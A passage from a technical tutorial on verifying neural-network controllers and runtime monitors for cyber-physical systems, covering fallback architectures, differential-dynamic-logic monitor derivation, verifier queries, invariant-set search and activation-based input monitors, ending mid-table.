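After an alarm fires, the rest of the system should not use the output as it normally would. Zheng and colleagues want a component to explicitly report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, so that other software can react. In the toy car, that software would apply the fallback, v = 0.

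Too many alarms can make a check useless. Prebet and colleagues used a method that normally restricts the network's actions only while the surroundings behave as the safety proof's model predicts. In early experiments, their highway simulator differed from the model so much that this condition would have switched off the protection in most states. They replaced it with a weaker condition, which only tests whether the current state lies inside the invariant. This kept the protection running but removed the test of whether the surroundings matched the model, which was the assumption that was failing.

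### What silence means

A faulty output can lie within the bound. At p = 0.6, every velocity from −1 to −0.6 violates the safety condition, including the corrupted output of −0.9, yet these velocities make up 40% of the range that the interval check accepts. The affine bound allows only velocities from −0.04 to 0, so it excludes all of those unsafe velocities.

Even the affine check misses an output stuck at zero. The car stands still, which is harmless, but no check detects that the network has stopped working. Adding the other upper bound, v ≤ −0.5(p − 1), would help because a car standing still at p = 3 violates it.

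The wrong sensor reading is more serious. The car is at 0.4 but the sensor reports 2.4, so the network outputs −0.7, which would be appropriate for a car at 2.4. Every check passes because they all use the same reading as the network. Detecting this fault requires a second source of position information, such as another sensor.

If the reading is correct, passing both the input check and the affine check proves that the action is safe, however the machine arrived at v, because every velocity between the affine bounds is safe everywhere in the box. This holds even if the bound is wrong about the network, since the monitor has tested this particular output. An enforced affine check is in effect a stricter version of the action check. Passing the interval check instead does not prove that the action is safe, because some of the velocities it accepts are unsafe.

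A monitor can also report a probability, even when it raises no alarm. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, write the condition for verified safety as a logical formula over the proof's assumptions. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and their method combines the estimates according to the formula. In two case studies, the combined estimates predicted safety violations and were better calibrated than the individual ones, meaning they matched observed frequencies more closely. They are still statistical estimates, and a sensor that fails in a new way could make them wrong.

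### Safety from the action check alone

So far, the safety argument has relied on the bound, and the checks have tested its premises. The argument can instead rely on the action check. If the monitor applies the fallback v = 0 whenever that check fails, as in the Simplex architecture, the car is safe whatever the network outputs. This argument depends on an accurate reading of p but not on any property of the network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) accordingly describes the high-performance controller in such a design as untrusted.

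The bound adds a guarantee that the monitor won't interrupt the network inside the box. Since p + g(p) ≥ 0.5 throughout the box, every network output there passes the action check. Without a monitor, the same inequality proves that the car is safe. Teuber and colleagues prove this kind of statement for every state in the invariant, so a monitor would never need to intervene there.

If the car relies on the bound alone, a false bound can lead to a crash. With an enforced action check, a false bound can at worst make the car stop unexpectedly at times. The car's safety then depends on a one-line condition, the fallback, the sensor and the proof about the car's motion, not on the verifier's far more complicated code. Enforcing an action check seems clearly the better design where the check takes little compute and a reliable fallback exists.

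Interruptions still matter, because a car that keeps falling back to v = 0 is safe but useless. In a Simplex design, they also depend on how much is known about the fallback controller. The monitor has to switch while that controller can still recover, so it needs a region of states from which recovery is certain. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tightness of this region limits how much freedom the untrusted controller has. If the region is smaller than it needs to be, the monitor switches too early.

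One system for path tracking in mobile robots uses several safe controllers instead of one. It constructs the safe region during operation to suit the current context, and it can switch between the safe controllers to improve recovery. The system stayed safe under injected faults and shielded a learned controller that was trained to imitate demonstrations and had no certificate. Without a certificate, a designer can measure how often the fallback takes over in tests, but cannot rule out that it will do so in some untested state. A bound on the network can rule this out, at least inside the verified region.

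The input check, by contrast, can be a bad trigger for the fallback. At p = 5 the car is outside the box, so an enforced input check would set v = 0. The car would then stay at 5, and the check would fire forever. The action check accepts the network's output of −2, which takes the car to 3 and into the verified region. If both checks are available, it makes more sense to enforce the action check and log input check failures as warnings that the guarantee against interruptions does not currently apply.

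If a system lacks a safe fallback or a simple action check, its safety has to come from the bound, so the input check is essential.

### From one step to a whole trip

A car that takes one safe step may end up outside the box, where the bound no longer covers the next step. To see whether this can happen here, combine the lower bound with the upper bound v ≤ 0:

0.5 ≤ 0.6p + 0.2 ≤ p + g(p) ≤ p ≤ 3.

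Every step that starts in the box also ends in it, so the box is an invariant. Because the car moves in a straight line, it also stays in the box during the step, even if the controller makes its next choice early. The monitor therefore needs the input check only at the start, because by induction the check would pass every time after that.

The check may still be worth keeping because it takes only two comparisons per step. An alarm now means that an assumption behind the induction has failed, perhaps because the car is rolling downhill or someone has pushed it.

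Proving that the system stays in the box requires a tighter bound than proving that a single step is safe. Cutting the box at 1.5 gives a lower bound of 0.25 on the next position. That position is safe but outside the box, so this bound doesn't prove that the box is an invariant. Cutting at 1 and 2 instead gives a bound that does prove it. The network outputs 0 on the first piece, at least −0.5 on the second and at least −1 on the third, so the next position is always at least 0.5.

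In their survey of assumptions, Li and colleagues found that many safety claims hold only for declared starting states, and they warn that users may think such claims hold everywhere. Checking the starting state lets the system enforce this restriction.

### When the sensor is slightly wrong

The induction assumes that the network receives the exact position. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* describes noise in the measurements as inevitable.

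In response, this 2021 paper presents a monitor that uses live measurements and has a design that does not depend on the network's size. However, researchers often leave sensing out of their stated assumptions. In the survey by Li and colleagues, sensing and perception together made up only 8.5% of the labels they assigned to assumptions.

Suppose the car's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction. Call the reading m, so that the true position p is at least m − 0.2. The network receives m, and if m is in the box, the affine bound gives

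p + g(m) ≥ (m − 0.2) + (−0.4m + 0.2) = 0.6m ≥ 0.3.

The next position is still safe, but the next reading may be outside the box. For example, the car could be at 0.3 while the sensor reports 0.5. The network outputs 0, the car stays at 0.3, and the next reading could be as low as 0.1. The bound does not cover that input, so the monitor has to repeat the input check at every step.

With the fallback in place, a car whose first reading is in the box never gets closer to the wall than 0.3. If a reading is in the box, the next position is at least 0.3, and if it isn't, the car stands still.

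The designer could instead drop the repeated check by proving more in advance, treating the sensor error e as a second input to the graph and bounding p + g(p + e) for p from 0.5 to 3 and e from −0.2 to 0.2. A single pass shows only that the next position is at least about 0.35, which does not prove that the car stays in the box. Splitting the range at p = 0.8 solves this. Below 0.8, the reading is at most 1, so the network outputs 0 and the car stays where it is. Above 0.8, the affine bound puts the next position at 0.63 or more. The box is therefore an invariant for the true position despite the error, and the input check is again needed only at the start. The first reading must be between 0.7 and 2.8 to ensure that the true position is in the box.

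The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues has a general condition for bounded disturbances. It uses a function V of the state, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, rather like the energy of a swinging pendulum. Suppose that each step reduces V by at least a fraction κ, except that the disturbance can add up to ν. If V starts at or below some level ρ, then after one step it is at most

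(1 − κ)ρ + ν,

which is no more than ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. The states with V ≤ ρ then form an invariant, provided that the steps also stay inside the box on which the verifier works. The verifier proves the condition on a single step, for every combination of state and disturbance in a box, and the algebra extends it to every later step.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses alpha-beta-CROWN to prove a similar property when part of the plant is also uncertain. The signal from the uncertain part generally has no fixed limits, so it cannot be added as another dimension of the box. The method instead writes the signal as a function of the state, the disturbance and additional parameters.

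### Searching for invariant sets

The box from 0.5 to 3 happened to be an invariant, but finding one is hard for most systems. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) addresses the case where the controller is already fixed, for instance because a manufacturer has submitted it for certification.

As with the car, their basic test is whether alpha-beta-CROWN can prove that every state in a box leads to a state in the same box.

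However, the invariant sets of a strongly nonlinear system are rarely boxes, so Song and colleagues look for new coordinates in which one of them is a box. They train an *invertible neural network*, a network with an exact inverse, to translate states into these coordinates. The candidate set is always the cube in which each new coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and training changes which states the cube corresponds to.

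The training procedure samples points inside the cube and on its faces, uses gradients to search for points from which the system leaves the cube, and revisits difficult points from earlier rounds. It penalises any point from which the system, within three steps, leaves a cube with sides 0.5% shorter. A further penalty keeps the centre of the set close to a state that experts have chosen.

Training covers only a sample of points and a few steps, so it doesn't prove invariance. After training, alpha-beta-CROWN analyses the full chain from the new coordinates to the state, then to the next state, and back to the new coordinates. If every point in the cube returns to the cube, the corresponding set of original states is also invariant.

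Song and colleagues tried this on 45 controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning. Twenty balanced a pendulum (two state variables), 20 balanced a pole on a cart (four), and five flew a simplified aircraft that takes off and lands vertically (six). The networks were small, with 128 neurons for the pendulum and the cart and 24 for the aircraft. The method found and proved an invariant set for all 45 controllers. The time limit was long enough that the verifier never reached it.

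A comparison method found none, but it is meant to adjust the controller and the invariant set together, and Song and colleagues had to freeze the controller to make the comparison. Its failure is therefore weak evidence for the new method, and the 45 proofs are much better evidence.

The sets vary greatly in size relative to the preferred box that experts had specified for each system. The median pendulum set had 73% of the box's volume. The median cart set had 39%, and individual cart sets ranged from 3.7% to 150%. The aircraft sets had only 0.016% to 0.025%, so the proof would cover at most about one in 4,000 starting states chosen at random from the box.

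The shape of the aircraft sets also affects the input check. The sets are not especially narrow along any state variable, but a typical one has a volume of about 0.012, while the smallest box around it has a volume of about 4.2. The set therefore fills roughly 0.3% of the box, and most of the states accepted by a monitor that only compared each variable with its range would be outside the invariant. To reject those states, the monitor would have to run the invertible network on the current state and check that all six new coordinates lie between −1 and 1. This still takes little compute, but it puts a second neural network inside the monitor.

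An invariant set makes the system safe only if it contains no unsafe states, which requires a separate check. The proofs also assume a model that moves in discrete steps and gives the controller the exact state. Between steps, a real pendulum or aircraft could briefly leave the set. To handle this, Song and colleagues enlarge the set by the largest possible deviation and require that the enlarged set contain no unsafe states. They add that the deviation is often small enough to ignore in practice if the control period is short enough, but a designer who ignores it is relying on experience rather than the proof.

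## Deriving the monitor and the verifier's query from one safety proof

So far, the toy car's action check has come from a two-line argument about straight-line motion, and the claim to verify about the network was the same inequality with g(p) in place of v. A car with real brakes needs longer formulas, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. André Platzer and his co-authors have built tools that derive both the monitor's condition and the verifier's query from a single computer-checked safety proof.

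### The car as a program

The proof uses *differential dynamic logic*, or dL, a logic for systems in which software decisions alternate with continuous motion. The designer describes the system as a *hybrid program*, built from statements like these:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `v := *` | Gives v an arbitrary value |
| `?(p + Tv > 0)` | Lets the run continue only if the condition holds |
| `t := 0` | Sets the clock t to zero |
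| `{p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}` | Lets p change at rate v and t at rate 1, for any length of time that keeps t ≤ T |
| `a; b` | Runs a, then b |
| `(a)*` | Repeats a any number of times |

For the toy car, the controller `ctrl` is `v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0`, and the motion `plant` is the fourth line of the table. The whole system is `(ctrl; plant)*`. The clock ensures that the controller runs again within T seconds.

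This controller allows every velocity that passes the test, rather than computing one. dL users call this kind of controller description a *control envelope*.

In dL, programs can appear inside formulas. The formula [a]ψ means that ψ is true after every run of program a, and ⟨a⟩ψ means that ψ is true after at least one run. The car's safety claim is

T > 0 and p > 0 → [`(ctrl; plant)*`] p > 0.

Because the loop can repeat any number of times and the motion can stop at any moment, this covers every instant of a trip of any length. To prove it, the designer supplies an invariant, here p > 0, and shows that it holds at the start, that it implies safety, and that one round of the loop preserves it. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the steps. The method also works for many motions whose equations have no closed-form solution.

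### A formula over old and new values

When the car is running, a monitor has two sets of numbers, the values before the controller acted and the values after. Write p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ for the new ones. The monitor has to decide whether the envelope allows the change from old to new, which in dL is the formula

⟨`ctrl`⟩(p = p⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺).

A monitor cannot evaluate this directly, because `v := *` has infinitely many possible results. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use the theorem prover to remove the program from the formula one statement at a time. The clock reset turns t = t⁺ into 0 = t⁺. The test adds the condition p + Tv > 0. The arbitrary choice then leaves the requirement that some v satisfies both p + Tv > 0 and v = v⁺, and since v⁺ is the only candidate, it can take the place of v. The result is

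p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0.

The middle part is the familiar action check. The other two parts require that the controller not overwrite the position and that it reset the clock. Both are easy to forget when writing a monitor by hand. The formula contains only arithmetic on known numbers, and it comes with a proof that the envelope allows any change satisfying it.

Monitoring the safety condition itself, or the invariant, catches a violation too late, as Mitsch and Platzer show with a water tank. The tank's current level x must not rise above m, and a controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, at least once every ε seconds. A monitor that checks the water level raises its alarm when the tank is already overflowing. The derived formula requires the controller's new flow, f⁺, to lie between −1 and (m − x)/ε. With m = 10, x = 9.5 and ε = 1, it rejects any inflow above 0.5 while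 the tank still has room.

The same technique can produce a *model monitor*, which compares successive sensor readings with the equations of motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that this goes beyond the Simplex architecture, whose monitors only guard the controller's decisions.

### Using the formula as a monitor with a fallback

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a pipeline that turns a proved dL model into an executable monitor. Their example is a ground robot at distance d from an obstacle. Its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least every ε seconds. Apart from bookkeeping, the derived formula is

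(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

The robot may choose any speed if it has room to drive at top speed for a full interval, and it may always stop. In each cycle, the program reads the sensors, runs the untrusted controller and evaluates the formula. If the formula is true, the program sends the controller's choice to the motors. If it is false, or rounding makes the result unclear, the program sends the fallback. It then checks the next readings against the model of the motion. Bohrer and colleagues proved in dL that this loop keeps the robot safe as long as the readings fit the model.

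How often the monitor interrupts depends partly on the envelope. Suppose V = 1, ε = 0.5 and d = 0.4. At a speed of 0.5, the robot would travel only 0.25 before the next decision, but the formula rejects that speed because at full speed the robot would travel 0.5, which is more than d. An envelope with the test d ≥ εv would have allowed it. A designer who wants fewer interruptions can prove a more permissive envelope without changing the network.

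### Using it to filter ranked actions

Some networks score several actions, but a plain monitor ignores this ranking when it applies the fallback. Justified Speculative Control, a method by Fulton and Platzer, evaluates the formula for each action and takes the highest-ranked action that passes. Developers can also use the method during training.

In the highway tests, this made little difference. Prebet and colleagues report that the filter chose to idle, neither braking nor accelerating, in 6.3% of time steps, while the plain monitor never did. Behind a braking car, both had the same average reward. The network had only three actions to choose from, and a longer list might favour the filter more. But a filter can't try every option when the action is a continuous value, such as a steering angle or an exact acceleration. It also needs the list to include at least one safe action in every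 state.

### Using it as a query for the verifier

The third use requires no monitor on the controller at all. Teuber and colleagues call their method VerSAILLE. It poses one question to a neural-network verifier: is there an input x that satisfies

invariant(x) and not monitor(x, g(x))?

For the toy car, this means searching for a position p > 0 with p + T·g(p) ≤ 0. By their soundness theorem, if a sound verifier reports that no such input exists, the original safety formula remains true when the network replaces the envelope, for an unlimited number of rounds.

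The proof is an induction over rounds. The system starts inside the invariant. If it is inside at the start of a round, the network's choice satisfies the monitor formula, because the verifier has ruled out every exception. The envelope therefore allows that choice. The original proof covers every choice the envelope allows, so the system is still inside the invariant at the end of the round.

To state this in dL, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program that picks arbitrary outputs and keeps only those equal to g(x). They need this "mirror" only for the theorem. Nobody has to run it or analyse it in KeYmaera X, since the verifier checks the network and the dL proof only has to cover the motion.

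The toy car's invariant, p > 0, has no upper limit, but a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN needs a box, with lower and upper limits on each input. The theorem lets the designer restrict the model to a range of values by adding a test at the end of each round. In dL, however, the guarantee excludes runs that fail a test, so it doesn't cover a car that leaves the range.

For the toy car with T = 1, a single backward pass proves that p + g(p) is at least 0.01 for every p from 0.01 to 5. Because the network also never drives away from the wall, a car that starts in this range stays in it. Without such an argument, the system needs an input check. The range cannot start at 0 because p + g(p) equals 0 there, which violates the strict inequality even though p = 0 lies outside the invariant.

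### Why the formulas contain squares

The toy car changes its velocity instantly. A car that instead brakes at rate B while closing a gap at speed s needs a distance of s²/(2B) to stop closing it, so both the invariant and the monitor formula contain s².

In the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues, p is the gap to the car ahead and v is the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the cars are getting closer. The invariant is p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B). If the controller chooses a relative acceleration a for T seconds, the gap becomes p + Tv + T²a/2 and its rate of change becomes v + Ta. The new gap must leave enough room to brake:

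p + Tv + T²a/2 > (v + Ta)²/(2B).

A second condition deals with the motion during the interval. The study used B = 100 and T = 0.1. If the gap is 5 and is closing at a speed of 25, braking needs a distance of 3.125, so the state is inside the invariant. With a = 0, the gap shrinks to 2.5 while braking still needs 3.125, so a = 0 fails the formula. Full braking passes because it leaves a gap of 3 when braking needs only 1.125. A network with four layers of 64 neurons made an unsafe choice near this state, and the simulated car crashed.

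The inequality contains the square of an input, the square of an output and the product of that input and output. Realistic formulas also join many such inequalities with "and" and "or". The verifiers considered by Teuber and colleagues accepted only linear inequalities in a fixed arrangement.

### How Mosaic reduces them to linear queries

Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic to bridge this gap. It first adds linear approximations to the formula and keeps the original inequalities for later. For example, for speeds from 0 to 100, p ≥ v²/(2B) must hold if v is at most 50 and p is at least 12.5, or if v is above 50 and p is at least 50.

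Mosaic then divides the input space into regions that don't overlap and writes one linear query for each. Each query includes all the output conditions that matter in its region, so the verifier has to analyse the network there only once. In the aircraft study described below, a simpler rewriting method could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

An ordinary verifier, nnenum, answers the linear queries. Because the approximations are coarse, some of the counterexamples it finds do not violate the original formula. To rule these out, Mosaic uses the fact that a ReLU network is affine in a region around each counterexample. It computes the region and the affine function, then gives both to a solver for polynomial arithmetic along with the original inequalities. The solver's problem has no more unknowns than the network has inputs, however many neurons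 there are. If the region contains no real violation, Mosaic discards it and continues.

The combination is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks. For the four-layer cruise-control network, the fastest setting took 87 seconds and discarded 1,889 regions as false alarms.

### Posing the query to alpha-beta-CROWN

Teuber and colleagues list Beta-CROWN among the verifiers that cannot take arbitrary polynomial constraints, and expect that Mosaic could extend most such tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN could therefore replace nnenum. It returns a counterexample rather than a complete list of regions, so Mosaic would have to compute the region around that counterexample, exclude it and run the verifier again. Repeating these steps is reasonable for a nearly safe network, but slow for one with tens of thousands of bad regions.

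The other option is to put the polynomial into the computation graph. According to the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial, the tool can bound products, and it accepts claims joined with "or". The designer could add nodes that compute the margin

p + Tv + T²a/2 − (v + Ta)²/(2B),

where a is the network's output, and ask the tool to prove that every state in a box is either outside the invariant or has a positive margin. This extends the p + v node from the toy car, and the bounds stay sound. But the completeness theorem for ReLU networks no longer applies, because the lines and planes around a product remain approximate however many neurons the verifier splits.

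The edge of the invariant, where p = v²/(2B), would be especially hard to verify. Even full braking gives a margin of 0 there, so branch and bound could keep splitting boxes forever. A designer would probably have to leave a thin strip unproved and keep the action check for it.

A network that picks from a few fixed actions is easier to handle. In the highway study, the polynomials contain only the cars' positions and speeds, and the network's scores appear in simple comparisons. Wherever accelerating would be unsafe, the verifier must show that some other action scores higher.

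### Two safe aircraft networks and six unsafe ones

Teuber and colleagues tested the whole method on networks for the vertical version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. Each network computes advice for the pilot to climb or descend, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. Each has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The safety proof came from Jeannin and colleagues, who had earlier proved a dL envelope for this problem without any network in mind. A collision here means two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

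The results cover intruders in level flight:

| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
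| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network's advice to the pilot changed from a climb to a strong descent, which caused a collision six seconds later. Finding a first counterexample took between about two minutes and 1.4 hours. Most of the remaining time went into listing all the others.

The number of regions measures how finely the network divides up the unsafe inputs. It doesn't measure how likely a collision is, because one large region can be worse than a thousand tiny ones.

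The two "safe" results hold only within a limited scope. They exclude the advice "clear of conflict", as the earlier proof did, and a partial search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for these two networks as well. Within that scope, the results prove safety for unlimited time for networks that other researchers had trained. The proof for "do not climb" needed the polynomial solver because the linear approximations alone produced false counterexamples.

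### The highway networks

Prebet and colleagues applied the same process to the highway network that crashed behind a braking car in 99.6% of 1,000 runs on its own, and in none with the monitor or the filter. They first proved an envelope safe for two cars in one lane. The proof assumes that the front car may brake as hard as physically possible, while the car behind is guaranteed only a weaker braking force. An acceleration is safe if the car behind can hold it for up to T seconds and still stop short of where the front car would stop.

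They then added the rule that turns the network's three scores into an action, and proved that anything the extended model can do, the first model could also do. They used the monitor formula for the extended model in both the runtime tests and verification. The runtime tests used a Python version of the monitor, which lacks VeriPhy's guarantees about the compiled program.

Verification found 14,917 counterexample regions in the first network. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking could have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front braked hard. A counterexample means that the other car's worst possible behaviour could lead to a crash, so a simulation that starts from one can still end safely, as many did.

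The second network trained in simulations where each car had a 15% chance per control round of starting an emergency stop. Simulations from its 11,059 counterexample regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking car. The network had completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but those runs show only that the crash rate is probably below about 0.3% for starting states drawn in the same way, whereas the verifier searched for the worst states.

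### Proof beforehand or checks at run time

In these studies, attempts at proof mostly ended in counterexamples, and other researchers had the same result. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks for each of two navigation tasks. On the first task, the five best networks had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. None of the hundreds of networks they analysed was safe everywhere.

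A runtime monitor avoids this problem because it works even when the network is unsafe, and it needs no change after retraining. The proof about the motion also still holds for a retrained network, so only the verifier has to be run again.

A ModelPlex formula takes a handful of arithmetic operations to evaluate, but other monitors can be slow. Corsi and colleagues used a *shield*, a component that checks each action against rules written in temporal logic and replaces it if necessary. With 1,000 rules, the shield made the system 31 to 40 times slower on the first task. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

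Proving safety beforehand is better where no good fallback exists or where interruptions would themselves be harmful. A failed proof attempt can also guide training. The four-layer cruise-control network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained it with about 13% of the training runs starting from the counterexample regions, and repeated this once. The new network was provably safe except at gaps below 0.08 with a relative velocity between −2 and 0.1.

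When a system relies on a monitor for safety, verification can still show where the monitor might have to intervene and how much a new round of training has helped.

### Monitoring only where the proof failed

A possible compromise for the retrained cruise-control network is to let it act without a monitor where the proof succeeded and to monitor it elsewhere. Teuber and colleagues propose an emergency-braking controller for the small region the proof did not cover, but they did not build one.

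Corsi and colleagues built a system of this kind, using the verifier Marabou and their temporal-logic shield instead of dL. A fast sampling method first divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions with known violations. Marabou then tries to prove that the seemingly safe regions are safe, and any region where it finds a counterexample is added to the unsafe ones. At run time, the system turns on the shield only when the current input is in an unsafe region.

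On the first task, a simple two-dimensional world with obstacles, the list had about 60,000 regions, and searching it at every step would have cancelled much of the saving. Corsi and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring regions into larger ones. This puts some safe inputs on the list, which wastes time but does no harm. The shield was then active 28.6% to 44.5% of the time, and the slowdown fell from a factor of 31–40 to a factor of 13–22.

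The guided shield had less overhead to remove in the second task, robot navigation without a map, because the full shield slowed the system by a factor of less than 5. For three of the five networks, the guided shield was active less than 4% of the time, but for the other two it was active more than half the time. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proof step on this task to save time, so the regions without a shield had only a statistical guarantee.

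The approach saves time when the monitor is slow. With a ModelPlex formula, checking whether the input is in an unproved region could take longer than evaluating the formula. The partial proof would still help the designer, because the fallback then has to work only in the unproved states.

### What the fallback must satisfy

For Bohrer and colleagues, a fallback is correct exactly when its action passes the monitor formula from every state that satisfies the invariant. For the toy car, setting v = 0 reduces the formula to p > 0, which is the invariant, so v = 0 is a correct fallback. In the cruise-control example, keeping the current speed is not, because it fails when the gap is 5 and closing at 25. Full braking is correct because the invariant requires the gap to be at least as large as full braking needs.

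The condition covers only states inside the invariant. The highway proof excludes starting states from which no fallback can prevent a crash, and VeriPhy's program checks the initial conditions before entering its loop.

The right fallback may also depend on the situation. In the highway model, the car brakes if the other car is ahead and accelerates if it is behind. The model contains only one other car, so it doesn't specify what to do with one car ahead and another behind.

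T has to cover the slowest complete cycle, including the sensor reading, the network and the monitor, or the fallback can come too late. Suppose the toy car is at p = 0.6 and a controller chooses v = −0.5. With T = 1, this velocity satisfies the formula, and after one second the car is at 0.1, where the fallback can still stop it. If the next decision takes 1.5 seconds, the car will be at −0.15 before the fallback can act. The designer could set T to 1.5, but that would rule out this velocity and many others that would be allowed on a faster computer. In VeriPhy, the program clears unused memory after every cycle, which makes the timing more predictable.

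### When the world departs from the model

A safety proof completed before deployment relies on the model of the motion as much as a monitor does. With VerSAILLE, the monitor no longer needs to check the network's choices, but it still needs to check the model.

A model monitor that demanded an exact match would constantly raise alarms, because real sensors never agree perfectly with an equation. For the ground robot, the exact prediction after t⁺ seconds is d⁺ = d − vt⁺. Bohrer and colleagues instead check the weaker condition on which their safety proof relies,

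d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺) and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

The robot must still have enough room to keep moving at speed v until the interval ends. A robot that moves more slowly than commanded meets this condition, and so does one that moves slightly faster than commanded but has room to spare.

If the check fails, VeriPhy's program leaves its loop and hands control to the user's emergency code. VeriPhy can no longer guarantee safety, because the proof that the fallback works used the same model. For example, stopping is safe in the model, but a robot with broken brakes will not stop. Detection can also come too late. A later paper on ModelPlex, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), shows that the monitor detects a violation at the earliest possible point. However, recovery is guaranteed only if the fallback had taken over when the violation began.

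If the designer can bound the deviation, Mitsch and Platzer's *prediction monitor* rejects any action that could become unsafe under the worst deviation within that bound. For example, if a slope can change the toy car's velocity by up to 0.1 in either direction, the check becomes p + T(v − 0.1) > 0. The fallback has to change too, since a car at p = 0.05 with v = 0 could roll into the wall within a second. Driving away from the wall at v = 0.1 would work.

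The highway study had many mismatches between model and simulator besides the "brake" action that could speed the car up. The simulated traffic followed a model for studying congestion and rarely braked hard, so training did little to teach the first network about emergency stops. The simulator also always gave the car full braking power, while the specification allowed for less.

The simulator's coarse time steps caused crashes that the proof had ruled out. Prebet and colleagues found that the car made an emergency stop but still crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 cases with a braking car.

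The relaxed model check that Prebet and colleagues used with Justified Speculative Control tests only whether the state is inside the invariant, so it can miss departures from the model. Suppose the toy car is at p = 3, receives the command v = −0.5, and a second later is at 2 instead of 2.5. A model monitor would raise an alarm, but the relaxed test passes because 2 is still positive. The system then relies on the next action check, which is valid only if the car now behaves as modelled, despite evidence that it may not.

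Even with the relaxed test, Prebet and colleagues had to widen the permitted speed range because the simulator sometimes produced speeds slightly outside it. Those speeds put the state formally outside the invariant, which would have switched off the filter. Switching off the filter when the model fails seems the wrong default on a real road, where braking would usually be better.

It is not always clear whether the model or the simulator is wrong. Prebet and colleagues could settle the meaning of "brake" by consulting the case study's written specification, but they warn that other projects may not have one.

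## Checking that an input satisfies the verifier's assumptions

Most of the networks discussed so far receive a few measured quantities, such as a gap or a speed, so the input check only has to compare each quantity with its range.

If a camera replaces the car's position sensor, a first network turns each picture into an estimate of p, and the controller acts on that estimate. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives this first network 10,000 inputs. The network's verified region should contain every picture the camera might take on this road, in any weather, and nothing else, but nobody knows how to write down such a set.

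### Why a box of pixels doesn't work

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the simplest box lets every pixel take any value in that range. Most pictures in this box are random noise. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that verification over this box always produces counterexamples, but they look so unlike real camera images that experts reject them. A tighter box would hardly help, because most pixels are dark in some training pictures and bright in others, so the smallest box around the training set is almost as large as the full one.

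Researchers often verify a much smaller region instead, which contains every image that differs from one known image by at most some amount Δ at each pixel. Such a proof might show that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel stops the network from recognising a particular photograph of a stop sign. If the camera then moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, pixels along sharp edges can change from dark to bright, which is far more than 0.01, so the proof doesn't cover the new photograph. Even after a thousand such proofs, a new picture will normally lie outside all the verified regions.

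The network's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input satisfies the verifier's assumptions. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothes. The networks classified about 4,000 of the pictures as some digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

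Their tutorial also points out that designers often define a system's intended operating conditions only through the data they collect. The training set is then the best available description of a valid input, and a monitor has to check whether a new picture resembles the training data.

### Recording an activation envelope

Comparing pixels is a bad way to judge whether two scenes are similar, because two pictures of the same bend can differ at every pixel. Neurons close to the network's output tend to respond to larger features, such as the bend itself, so similar scenes should produce similar values in those neurons. An *activation envelope* is a recorded range of these values.

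To build such a monitor, the designer runs the training images through the trained network, records the values of the chosen neurons, and stores a simple set that contains them all. At run time the network computes these neurons' values anyway, and the monitor raises an alarm if they fall outside the set.

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each neuron is on or off. If three neurons have the values 0.7, 0 and 1.2, their pattern is 101. The monitor keeps a separate set of patterns for each class, taken from training images that the network classified correctly. When the network classifies a new image as a 7, the monitor looks for the image's pattern in the set for 7.

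Requiring an exact match is too strict, because the digit network had 40 neurons in the monitored layer, which allows about 10¹² patterns, and the training set contains only 60,000 images. The monitor can therefore also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few positions. The table gives the results on validation images, of which the network misclassified 1.19%. The last column can be calculated from that error rate and the two columns before it.

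| Positions allowed to differ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong | Network errors that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
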